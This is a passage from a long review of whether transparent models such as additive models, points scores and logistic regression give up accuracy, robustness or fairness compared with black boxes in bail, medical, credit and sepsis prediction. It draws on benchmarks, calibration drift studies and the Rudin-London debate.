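| Customers leaving a bank | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Forest cover type | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Car evaluation | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Gesture phases | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

Logistic regression loses much of its accuracy on the last three datasets. For forest cover and cars, a single tree recovers most of the loss, so the main problem was the linear form, which Rudin also considers too restrictive. However, the forest cover tree was fitted to nearly 380,000 records and may be far too large to read. The car data are also among the cleaner datasets in Semenova and colleagues' experiments, and the theory predicts that cleaner data leave less room for accurate simple models.

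The gesture data are harder to explain. A single tree does much worse there than boosted trees, even though the boosted trees' own poor results might suggest that the data are noisy. A user therefore can't infer from a black box's error rate how much accuracy a simpler model would lose. Rudin and colleagues recommend testing this by fitting a black box to set a standard, then trying to match it with modern transparent methods.

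A transparent model is sometimes slightly less accurate than a black box. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model. Predictors built from explanations of the black box lost little of its accuracy. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with good explanations is a reasonable choice, much as Breiman advised. This test measures how much predictive information an explanation keeps, but not whether it gives the right reasons, and the law students' favourite description of the bail model did not give the right ones.

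### What the large comparisons found

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested sixteen transparent methods on 216 real datasets. It included no black boxes, so its results show only how much accuracy differs among transparent models. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that can also include terms for pairs of inputs, did best overall. On tasks that involved predicting a number, linear models were among the worst, while symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, scored close enough to the EBM that the difference could be due to chance. On tasks with two classes, the EBM had a slight lead, naive Bayes, an older method, fell behind, and the other methods' scores overlapped.

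The same study allows a rough test of the theory. If noise narrows the gap between flexible and rigid models, their scores should be closer on noisier data. When the task was to predict a number, noise instead seemed to hurt nearly all methods about equally. This test is weak because the study measured noise by how badly each case's nearest neighbour predicted its outcome, and that error is also high when examples are sparse or the true pattern is irregular.

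Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, did include black boxes. The 40 datasets consisted of 24 real ones and 16 artificial ones designed to test whether models could detect combinations of inputs. LightGBM and XGBoost are boosted trees, RuleFit adds up weighted rules taken from trees, and the two versions of IAIML, Krishnamoorthy's own method, add up short patterns:

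| Model | AUC, all data | AUC, real data | Components, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.9188 | 0.9080 | 3,273 |
| LightGBM | 0.9174 | 0.9094 | 3,415 |
| XGBoost | 0.9168 | 0.9079 | 1,708 |
| RuleFit | 0.9118 | 0.9003 | 131 |
| IAIML-R | 0.9105 | 0.9002 | 122 |
| IAIML-A | 0.9048 | 0.8980 | 120 |

On average, the EBM matched the boosted trees, and the two IAIML models trailed the top three by 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points. On the real data alone, the three compact models trailed by an average of 0.8 to 1.1 points. The differences were much larger on some individual datasets. On an artificial dataset with two important pairs of inputs among 100 features, IAIML-A had an AUC of 0.960, compared with 0.881 for XGBoost. On another, based on modular arithmetic, IAIML-A had an AUC of only 0.710, compared with 0.997 for IAIML-R.

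Compact models sometimes did best on small real datasets too. For hepatitis, heart disease and diabetes, with 155 to 768 patients each, the better of IAIML's two versions beat every other method by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Picking that version after seeing the results gives it a small unfair advantage, but its lead is consistent with Van Calster and colleagues' warning that flexible models fit noise when there are few patients.

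Newer black boxes have added little accuracy. Tabular foundation models are networks trained in advance on many tables so they can make predictions for a new one without further training. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compared them with boosted trees on four datasets. When the foundation models were more accurate, it was typically by less than one percentage point. On the income data, the foundation model TabICL was 1.7 points less accurate than XGBoost.

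### Transparent models with thousands of parts

The EBM that matched the boosted trees had 3,273 components on average, almost as many as LightGBM. It is transparent because a user can read its workings, but nobody could calculate its predictions by hand from a single page. Good results for additive models are therefore evidence that a transparent model gives up little accuracy, but they are little help in estimating how much a simple model gives up.

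Krishnamoorthy's component count makes EBMs look somewhat harder to read than they are, because it includes every cell in an EBM's lookup tables, and a person can take in dozens of cells at once by looking at a curve. Terms for pairs of inputs are harder to read, because each needs a surface or a heat map. In a bicycle rental example from *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), a model with such terms spreads the effect of the hour over one curve and seven surfaces. Without pair terms, the model averages working days and days off into one curve and becomes less accurate.

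The paper proposes drawing separate curves instead, such as one for working days and one for days off. On the bicycle data, these curves closed 83% of the gap in error between the model without pair terms and the model with them. In a study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from the curves than from heat maps. Pair terms can therefore make an additive model more accurate but harder to read, even though readability was the reason for choosing it.

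Other recent models are transparent in ways that help a reader even less. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) alters a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes, and every weight is visible. The altered model was 82.88% accurate on 55 datasets, within 0.2% of TabICL. But a user who asks why an applicant got a low score receives a list of past applicants and weights, and a large network that the user can't follow determines which applicants count as similar. Elhadri and colleagues propose a model that adds up features described by short rules. It scored 0.878 on the forest data, but an average prediction there involved 115 active features.

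Even the compact models in Krishnamoorthy's comparison have about 120 parts, and RuleFit's rules typically combine three or four conditions. None of these models is as simple as the bail rule or 2HELPS2B. Neither of the two large comparisons included points scores, so we can't tell from them how much accuracy such a score usually gives up. The favourable evidence for very small models comes from individual problems, such as the loan data and the bail records, and most of these involve noisy predictions about people.

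### Predicting reoffending

Predicting reoffending is the best-known of these problems. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, which can take in up to 137 facts about a defendant. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time when predicting whether people in a Florida county would reoffend within two years. A model with two inputs, age and number of earlier convictions, was right about 67% of the time. A more flexible model with seven inputs did no better. Online participants who read a short description of each defendant were also right about 67% of the time when the researchers pooled their answers.

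The finding about people depended on the conditions. In 2020, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues got nearly the same result when they repeated the experiment under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants didn't learn after each answer whether they had been right. Algorithms also beat people when both had more detailed information about each defendant. Feedback after each answer had apparently helped the original participants adjust their predictions, but judges don't get this feedback when they set bail.

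The finding about simple models has held up better. Rudin and colleagues cite three other comparisons to support their view that complex models predict reoffending no better than small additive models and points-based scores. Rudin co-wrote two of them. The third, Jung and colleagues' study of a bail rule, is independent evidence, though it concerns the related problem of predicting missed court dates. The COMPAS data also have a large Rashomon set, which is the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one. One program listed 1,365 small decision trees that met this standard.

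This agreement comes partly from how little any model can predict. In the version of the Florida data that Krishnamoorthy used, 45% of defendants reoffended, so a rule that always predicts "no" would be right 55% of the time. The two-input model improves on that by about 12 points, and nobody has done much better using the recorded facts. Accuracy on yes-or-no predictions also doesn't measure whether about 40% of the defendants given a 40% risk reoffend.

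### Medical predictions and their calibration

A 2019 review by Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues covered 282 comparisons of machine learning with logistic regression in medicine, drawn from 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. In the other 137, machine learning did better on average, by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of the apparent advantage of complex models may therefore have come from how researchers tested them.

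The review estimated no average difference, but at an AUC of 0.75 the margin of error allowed for one of more than three points in either direction. It also found that 79% of the studies hadn't addressed calibration, so it mainly compared discrimination.

A much larger study has since narrowed that uncertainty for one disease. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used an American health survey of 442,067 people to predict who reported ever having had a heart attack. Earlier models on such data had AUCs near 0.89. Those models used two facts that doctors often establish because of heart disease: a diagnosis of angina or coronary disease, and a chest scan. This is target leakage, in which an input is partly a consequence of the outcome. Without the two facts, all ten models lost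 about five AUC points:

| Model | 37 inputs | 15 inputs that people can report themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| EBM | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| TabICL | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

The EBM and CatBoost differ by 0.0009, or nine pairs of people in 10,000. Even plain logistic regression is only 0.35 points behind the best model. Cutting the inputs from 37 to 15 lowers accuracy by about two points, whichever model is used. The 15 inputs were the ones that need no doctor, not the most informative ones, so a better selection might lose less. Still, leaving out useful inputs here can reduce accuracy more than using a less flexible model.

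A readable model can also improve accuracy by letting people spot problems such as leakage. In Rudin's example of predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power company's engineers could read the logistic regression, so they found problems in the data, and the corrected model was more accurate. Test scores on a fixed dataset don't measure this benefit because they are computed as if the data were correct.

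Bin Tareaf and colleagues also measured calibration, which few of these comparisons do. Krishnamoorthy reports AUC, accuracy and F1 but no measure of calibration. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* calculated Brier scores, which partly depend on calibration, and still found no stable ranking of the classifiers.

In the heart study, the models with nearly equal AUCs had very different calibration errors. Only 5.7% of respondents had had a heart attack, so the researchers gave those cases extra weight when training most of the models, including the EBM and CatBoost. Giving the two groups equal total weight multiplies the predicted odds by about 17, so a true risk of 5.7% becomes a score of 50%. The weighted models had expected calibration errors between 0.23 and 0.29. Retraining without the weights reduced the error to 0.003 for the EBM and 0.002 for CatBoost. The two foundation models,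 which did not use the weights, had an error of 0.010 before recalibration. Recalibration reduced every model's error to 0.005 or less without changing how well it separated cases from non-cases, so the simpler models did not have to give up calibration either.

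## Do simple models hold up better when conditions change?

Most comparisons in the last section tested models on cases from the same source as the training data. In use, models have to predict cases that differ from those they were built on, which is called distribution shift. Patients may be older, the event may become rarer, or a test result may change in meaning. Simple models sometimes lose less accuracy when this happens, but there is much less evidence that they end up more accurate than complex ones, and their calibration can worsen just as much.

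### Why leaving things out can help

A model's error on new cases comes from bias, variance and noise in the outcomes. Bias comes from the form of the model, so it is the same whichever sample the analyst draws. Variance arises because a different sample would have produced different weights. A simple model usually has more bias and less variance than a flexible one.

Robyn Dawes gave a well-known example in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). An improper linear model doesn't estimate a separate weight for each input, and may give them all the same weight. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work as showing that equal weights can beat estimated ones when the errors in the estimates are larger than the real differences in the inputs' importance.

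Suppose an outcome is 0.6 times one input plus 0.4 times another, plus noise. The inputs are uncorrelated, and they and the noise each have a variance of 1. One analyst estimates two weights from n cases. Another estimates a single weight for both inputs, which will be close to 0.5. Leaving out the noise, their average squared errors are about

separate weights: 2/n

shared weight: 0.1² + 0.1² + 1/n = 0.02 + 1/n

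The 0.02 is bias, and the terms with n are variance. The shared weight does better with 25 cases (0.06 against 0.08), the two are equal with 50, and the separate weights do better with 200 (0.010 against 0.025).

When conditions change, the shared weight can be more accurate than the separate weights, even with unlimited data. Suppose the first analyst has learned the weights exactly and then uses the model at a hospital where the true weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The separate weights have an error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 there. The shared weight's error is still 0.02, because it is wrong by the same amount in both places.

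Investors who split their money equally among their investments benefit in a similar way. Optimising a portfolio requires estimates of how returns move together, and those relationships change too quickly to estimate well. *Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) cites a study by DeMiguel and colleagues in which the equal split outperformed optimised portfolios on returns that weren't used in the optimisation.

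Lin and colleagues work out when a linear model beats a flexible one in a new setting. They split the true pattern into a linear part, which is the same in both settings, and a nonlinear part, which is g in the old setting and h in the new one. The linear model leaves out the nonlinear part, so its extra error is the average of h². The flexible model still uses g, so its extra error is the average of (h − g)². The difference is

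flexible error − linear error = average of g² − 2 × average of (g × h)

The linear model therefore does better when

average of (g × h) / average of g² < 1/2

If the nonlinear pattern shrinks to 40% of its old size, the flexible model overshoots by 60% of the old pattern, while the linear model misses only 40% of it. With limited data, a flexible model's estimates also tend to be noisier, so the linear model can be more accurate even when more than half of the pattern remains.

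Such patterns change partly because some facts aren't recorded. A model's data doesn't include how ill a patient looks, but worried doctors may order a certain combination of tests, which the model can learn to use as a predictor. That combination may be worthless as a predictor at a hospital where doctors order tests differently.

The algebra doesn't show how often patterns shrink this much, and it assumes that the linear part never changes. In the two-hospital example, the linear part did change, so the ordinary linear model with separate weights did badly. A restriction helps when it leaves out the part of the pattern that changes, but Lin and colleagues point out that ignoring a stable curve only makes predictions worse.

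### The size of the fall and the final level

Lukas argues that in most high-stakes fields, simple models hold up better when conditions change. The paper reviews 15 fields and classifies ten as unstable, including intensive care, credit and sepsis. Lukas counts simple models as the winners in eight of those ten, but the winner is generally the model whose performance fell less, even if the other model was still more accurate after the change.

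In the intensive-care example, Lukas fitted two models to hospital stays from 2008 to 2014 and used them to predict deaths in later years:

| Model | AUC, 2008–2014 (training) | AUC, 2015–2016 | AUC, 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, nine inputs | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.739 |
| Neural network, all numeric inputs | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.760 |

The network ranked patients better than logistic regression did in both later periods. Lukas still counts this in favor of logistic regression, because its AUC rose by 0.006 between the first period and the last, while the network's fell by 0.194.

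A hospital can use the final AUC to see which model ranks its current patients better. The drop from the original AUC measures how far that original score could have misled a buyer who had no later results. A small drop alone does not make a model worth using. A model that gives every patient the same score has an AUC of 0.5 every year, so it would beat the network if the two were compared only on the size of the drop.

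The network's drop in score is also exaggerated, because 0.954 is its score on the patients it was trained on. A flexible network can partly memorise its training cases, while a regression with nine inputs hardly can. If the network had scored 0.78 on new patients from 2008 to 2014, overfitting would account for 17 of the 19 points it lost, and changing conditions for only two. The network also had more inputs, so the comparison can't separate the effects of flexibility and extra information.

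*Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality*, a study of lung cancer, has a fairer starting point. It tested several algorithms on held-back patients from 2018 to 2021 and found AUCs between 0.829 and 0.833. On patients from 2022, the AUCs were between 0.834 and 0.840, with boosted trees highest. None of the models got worse, though one year is a short test.

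Lukas's loan data are better evidence for simple models. A large neural network had an AUC of 0.720 on the loans it was trained on, from 2011 and 2012, and 0.681 on loans from 2015 and 2016. The AUC of a logistic regression with eight inputs rose by 0.020, to at least 0.694, which was higher than the network's on the later loans. Boosted trees had a training AUC similar to the network's and lost 0.020, so they probably did about as well as the logistic regression on the later loans.

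The regression's weights stayed the same throughout, so the improvement Lukas calls "anti-fragility" may just mean that the later loans were easier to rank. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of data that change over time, warns that a model's errors can fall even while the shift is harming its performance, because a model trained on the later cases would have done better still.

In Lukas's ten unstable fields, simple models performed better after the change in six, complex models did in three, and one was a tie. One of the six is sepsis, where the supposedly complex model, from the software company Epic, was a penalised logistic regression, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Without that case, simple models lead five to three, with one tie. Lukas describes the review as exploratory, and a count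 this close doesn't support a general rule.

### Tests on many datasets

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no predictions and measured accuracy on unseen cases before and after conditions changed. For the best boosted trees, accuracy fell by between 1.3 percentage points, when predicting incomes in new regions, and 34.5 points, when predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer a question correctly.

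Accuracy before the shift correlated with accuracy after it (0.81), partly because some tasks are easier than others. Methods designed to withstand shifts could reduce the fall in accuracy, but they were less accurate before the shift. Gardner and colleagues included no linear model, so we can't tell from their results how one would have done.

*Beyond IID* (2026) included linear and logistic regression among its 11 models. Its 142 datasets include some where the test cases come from a later period and others where they come from new groups, such as a hospital or country missing from the training data. Tree-based models and neural networks did best on the new groups, which suggests that flexibility isn't usually a handicap there.

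Some flexible models cope with change better than others. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports that in the TabReD benchmark, standard neural networks were fairly robust to changes over time, while methods that look up similar past cases did much worse than they had on shuffled data. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), logistic regression had an AUC of 0.653 on later borrowers, close to the 0.659 for boosted trees and above the 0.622 for a random forest.

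### How probabilities drift

If a new treatment halves every patient's risk, a model that was well calibrated will predict twice the actual risk, but it will still rank patients in the same order. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) concludes that differences between places and periods usually affect calibration more than discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk.

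EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery. Over 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. But its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end it was predicting nearly three deaths for every one that occurred. Its calibration drifted even though it is based on logistic regression, a simple kind of model.

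Complex models may drift less than simple ones. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, fitted seven models to 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals and tracked the models' performance for nine years. All seven continued to rank patients well but overestimated risk as kidney injuries became rarer. The overestimation grew over time for the regression models but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network.

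Bias may be part of the reason. Suppose a risk is flat until age 60 and then climbs steeply. A logistic regression fitted mostly to younger patients will have too shallow a slope for older ones, so its predictions will get worse as the hospital admits more of them, even if the risk at each age never changes. A flexible model fitted to enough older patients can fit the change in slope. But bias can't be the whole explanation, because *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, which also covers deaths within 30 days of admission, found that a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest.

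Other studies favour regression. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmission that measured the calibration slope. The slope is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 when predictions are too extreme. In later periods it was about 1 for logistic regression and between 0.88 and 0.93 for boosted trees and random forests. Davis and colleagues' main finding is about a different error, predictions that are too high on average, so the two results don't contradict each other.

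A poor calibration slope on later data can come from a problem the model already had rather than from drift. In the credit study, the random forest's predictions were already too extreme for borrowers like those in its training data, where its slope was about 0.58. On later borrowers, the slope was about 0.64.

### What recalibration costs

The simplest remedy for drift is to keep the model and adjust its probabilities by multiplying the log-odds by one number and adding another. Vodrahalli and colleagues used the same formula to exaggerate an AI's confidence. For EuroSCORE at the end of the period, subtracting about 1 from the log-odds would have roughly corrected the average prediction, changing a predicted risk of 20% to about 8%.

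Recalibrating a model requires estimating one or two new numbers, whether the model has five weights or five million. Simple models are easier to refit, because refitting means estimating all the weights again. Lukas attributes this advantage to recalibration, where it doesn't apply. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that refitting never outperformed recalibration and often needed far more data to do as well.

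Refitting a model to too little data can make it less accurate. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* tested ways of updating a score for four later surveys. Refitting the score to 250 new responses lowered the AUC by about four points compared with leaving it unchanged. A typical sample of 250 contained only 19 to 27 suicide attempts, too few to estimate the weights well.

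Recalibration also requires data on outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that checking a model takes at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. At a mortality of 2.8%, a hospital that performs 500 operations a year would need about seven years, or 3,600 operations, to record 100 deaths. Conditions may have changed again by then. Pooling data from several hospitals would be faster but could hide differences between them.

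In the credit study, recalibration removed 64% to 93% of the expected calibration error (ECE). But the researchers used outcomes from the period they were predicting, and a lender wouldn't have those outcomes yet. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) found that even with recent data, recalibrating predictions of ad clicks sometimes made them worse, depending on how much of that data was used.

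### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model updates each patient's score every 15 minutes so that staff can treat sepsis early. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

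Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, they report an AUC of 0.63 and poor calibration. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

Distribution shift explains only part of the gap. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to different definitions of sepsis and its onset, since Epic had relied on billing codes. Wong and colleagues add that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by detecting that suspicion.

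Performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that AUCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

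In 2022 Epic replaced the logistic regression with boosted trees that each hospital system tunes on its own records. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new model did better at every site, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had also changed how it built the model and added local tuning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the more flexible model type alone. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

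The new scores still don't mean the same thing everywhere. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At these cut-offs, 74% to 87% of the patients who triggered an alert did not have sepsis.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group that had trained it locally on about 250,000 visits. The researchers caution that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. Read as probabilities, the scores had an ECE of 0.05 for the definition of sepsis used in training, which is large when only 2.9% of visits met that definition. The researchers detected no drift in performance over nearly six months, which is short compared with the nine years that Davis and colleagues followed their kidney models.

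## Which kind of model should make or guide high-stakes decisions?

On records about people, a transparent model often predicts as well as a black box. If it does so on local cases, there is little reason to choose the black box. The choice is harder when the black box is slightly more accurate, because someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for transparency. The choice also depends on whether the model makes the decision or only advises a doctor or judge who can overrule it.

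### The case for transparent models

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) is the best-known argument for transparent models. Much of it concerns how models are used in practice. COMPAS, the commercial reoffending score, needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If staff enter each fact wrongly 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. For a rule with three inputs, it is 3%. Such mistakes sometimes change bail decisions, so two people with identical records can be treated differently.

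Judges also have information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current charge, so the judge has to allow for that separately. Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this omission. With a readable model, they would see at once that the factor was missing.

Explaining a black box afterwards can mislead people about how it works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal record. ProPublica may therefore have made the opposite mistake to the law students described earlier, who trusted a model because its description left race out.

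On the Florida data, three rules predict arrest about as accurately as COMPAS. They predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. A company could not charge courts much for these rules, but Rudin points out that companies profit from complicated, secret scores and suffer nothing when a mistake keeps someone in prison. She therefore suggests two possible laws. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate transparent model exists. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task.

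The ban would be hard to apply. Measured accuracy varies by chance from one test sample to another, so a regulator would have to decide how close two models' scores must be to count as equal. Rudin also admits that building good transparent models takes expertise that many organisations lack, and that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work. The reporting rule avoids most of these problems and would give buyers the figure they need. Neither law would ensure that people use a readable model well, since seeing a model's weights sometimes made people worse at catching its errors.

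### The case for tested accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium. They rely on trials, which have often been a better guide than theory. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. With a less accurate diagnostic model, doctors miss more illnesses and send more healthy people for unnecessary tests, so London thinks always preferring simpler models can lead to deaths.

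London and those who agree with Rudin would draw different lessons from a well-known neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The developers chose a less accurate but readable model in which they could see this pattern and correct it. London argues that the network was right about the risk under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question, such as which patients can safely go without intensive care.

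But someone has to notice that the question is different. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem, because those patients with asthma had intensive care too. A readable model could reveal it before anyone was hurt. A careful trial of the new use, which London recommends, could also reveal it, but would take longer and put some patients at risk.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers in this debate and found no consensus. One objection to London is that a drug that works in a trial usually works elsewhere, but a model may fail at a different hospital. A model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many photographs unusable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that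 better data and testing would address this problem but explanations would not. The evidence on drift supports them, since heart-surgery scores also became badly calibrated even though they were readable.

Another objection is that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows why she chose it for this patient, and would reconsider if the patient were unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can make the same comparison with the people in a model's training data. She can do so only if the developers publish who those people were.

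An accurate model doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors respond to its advice differently than to their own judgment. But this doesn't always favour readable models, since the fashion company's employees made better use of a model they couldn't follow.

Some of London's critics defend explanations on other grounds. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reject the charge that preferring readable systems is a "lethal prejudice". *“Just” accuracy* accepts that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works, but argues that procedural fairness requires an explanation when a model allocates medical resources. Patients who don't get a scarce organ may want to know why, even if the decision was right.

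Blackman and Veerapen are convinced by the case against black boxes that act on their own, but not by the case against all black boxes in medicine. They criticize many papers for treating a model that advises a doctor as if it replaced the doctor.

### Can a simpler model be less fair?

People often expect a simple model to be fairer because anyone can check it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplifying a model can cost both accuracy and fairness. In their setting, a college, lender or employer ranks applicants and accepts them from the top down. Each applicant belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. The theorem makes four assumptions:

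- Applicants with the same features x have the same chance of success, q(x), whichever group they belong to.
- Better features are relatively more common in group A. If q(x) > q(x′), then the ratio of A to D applicants is higher among those with features x than among those with x′.
- Different sets of applicants never have exactly the same average chance of success by coincidence.
- The simple model sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest. It gives everyone in a cell the cell's true average, and at least one cell mixes people with different chances.

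For every such model, there is a more complex one that does at least as well on both the average quality of the applicants accepted and the share of them from group D, no matter how many places there are. For some numbers of places, the more complex model does strictly better on both.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose 200 students apply to a college, and their chance of graduating depends only on the quality of their essay:

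| | Strong essay (80% graduate) | Weak essay (40% graduate) | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 40 | 64% |
| Group D | 30 | 70 | 52% |
| Everyone | 90 | 110 | 58% |

For simplicity, the college ignores essays. Every applicant then has the same score, 58%, so the college fills its 30 places by lottery. On average, 15 places go to group D, and 58% of the admitted students graduate. If the college instead admitted the 30 students from group D with strong essays, group D would get every place and 80% would graduate. With more than 30 places, the college could admit these students first and fill the remaining places by lottery. It would never do worse than the plain lottery on either graduation rate or places for group D.

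Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that leaving out information creates a reason to discriminate. Knowing an applicant's group doesn't help a college predict who will graduate unless it ignores the essays. Then group does help, because 64% of group A would graduate and only 52% of group D, so a college that cared only about graduation would give its first 100 places to group A. Something similar may have happened when American localities barred employers from asking about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after the change.

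This second result covers any simplified score that ignores group membership, and so does a more general version of the first. Both therefore apply to points tables like the bail rule, if each point total is assigned the true average risk of the people who receive it.

The theorem doesn't show that complex models are fairer in general. If the college reads all the essays and admits the 90 students with strong ones, 80% of them graduate, but only a third come from group D, compared with half under the lottery. The rule that beat the lottery on both graduation rate and group D's share had to use group membership, which the law may forbid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that institutions do openly consider some kinds of disadvantage, such as where an applicant lives.

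The theorem's assumptions are also demanding. It assumes that every cell gets its true average, but a real model has to estimate averages from data, and a complex model may have few cases per cell. The theorem also requires more than a lower average outcome for group D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which group D's average is lower (17.4% against 18.2%), but its members do better than group A's among people with the same value of the most important feature. Giving the simplified model group membership then helps group D.

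### How many errors must a reviewer catch?

A less accurate model can still lead to better decisions if people correct enough of its errors. Let a be the model's accuracy, k the share of its errors that a reviewer catches, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. For yes-or-no decisions, where overturning a wrong answer always gives the right one,

final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)k

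Suppose a black box is right 90% of the time, and its reviewer catches 10% of its errors and overturns 2% of its right answers. Final accuracy is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 89.2%. The review has made the decisions slightly worse, because the 1.8 right answers lost in every 100 outnumber the one error caught. With f still at 2%, the table shows what it would take for a transparent model to match that result:

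| Transparent model's accuracy | Share of errors the reviewer must catch |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 89% | 18% |
| 88% | 25% |
| 85% | 39% |

Being able to read the model can also lead a reviewer to overturn more of its right answers, as people might when they think they can improve on a simple rule. If the reviewer of the 88% model overturned 5% of its right answers, the reviewer would have to catch 47% of its errors.

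These figures are illustrative. An organisation could measure its own k and f by giving reviewers old cases with known outcomes, once with each model.

The formula also treats all errors alike. Suppose the 90% model misses eight illnesses in every 100 patients and raises two false alarms, while the 88% model misses four and raises eight. If a missed illness does five times as much harm as a false alarm, then before any review the 90% model's errors do as much harm as 42 false alarms, and the 88% model's do as much as 28.

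### Readable rules for donor kidneys

An organisation can use different kinds of model for different cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) used readable rules for most donor kidneys and passed the uncertain ones on. In the United States, compatible patients are offered a kidney in order of priority. The kidney deteriorates during the delay caused by each refusal, and in 2023 nearly 30% of recovered kidneys were never transplanted. If a kidney looks hard to place, the organisation responsible for placing it can offer it out of order. This may save the kidney, but it passes over patients with higher priority.

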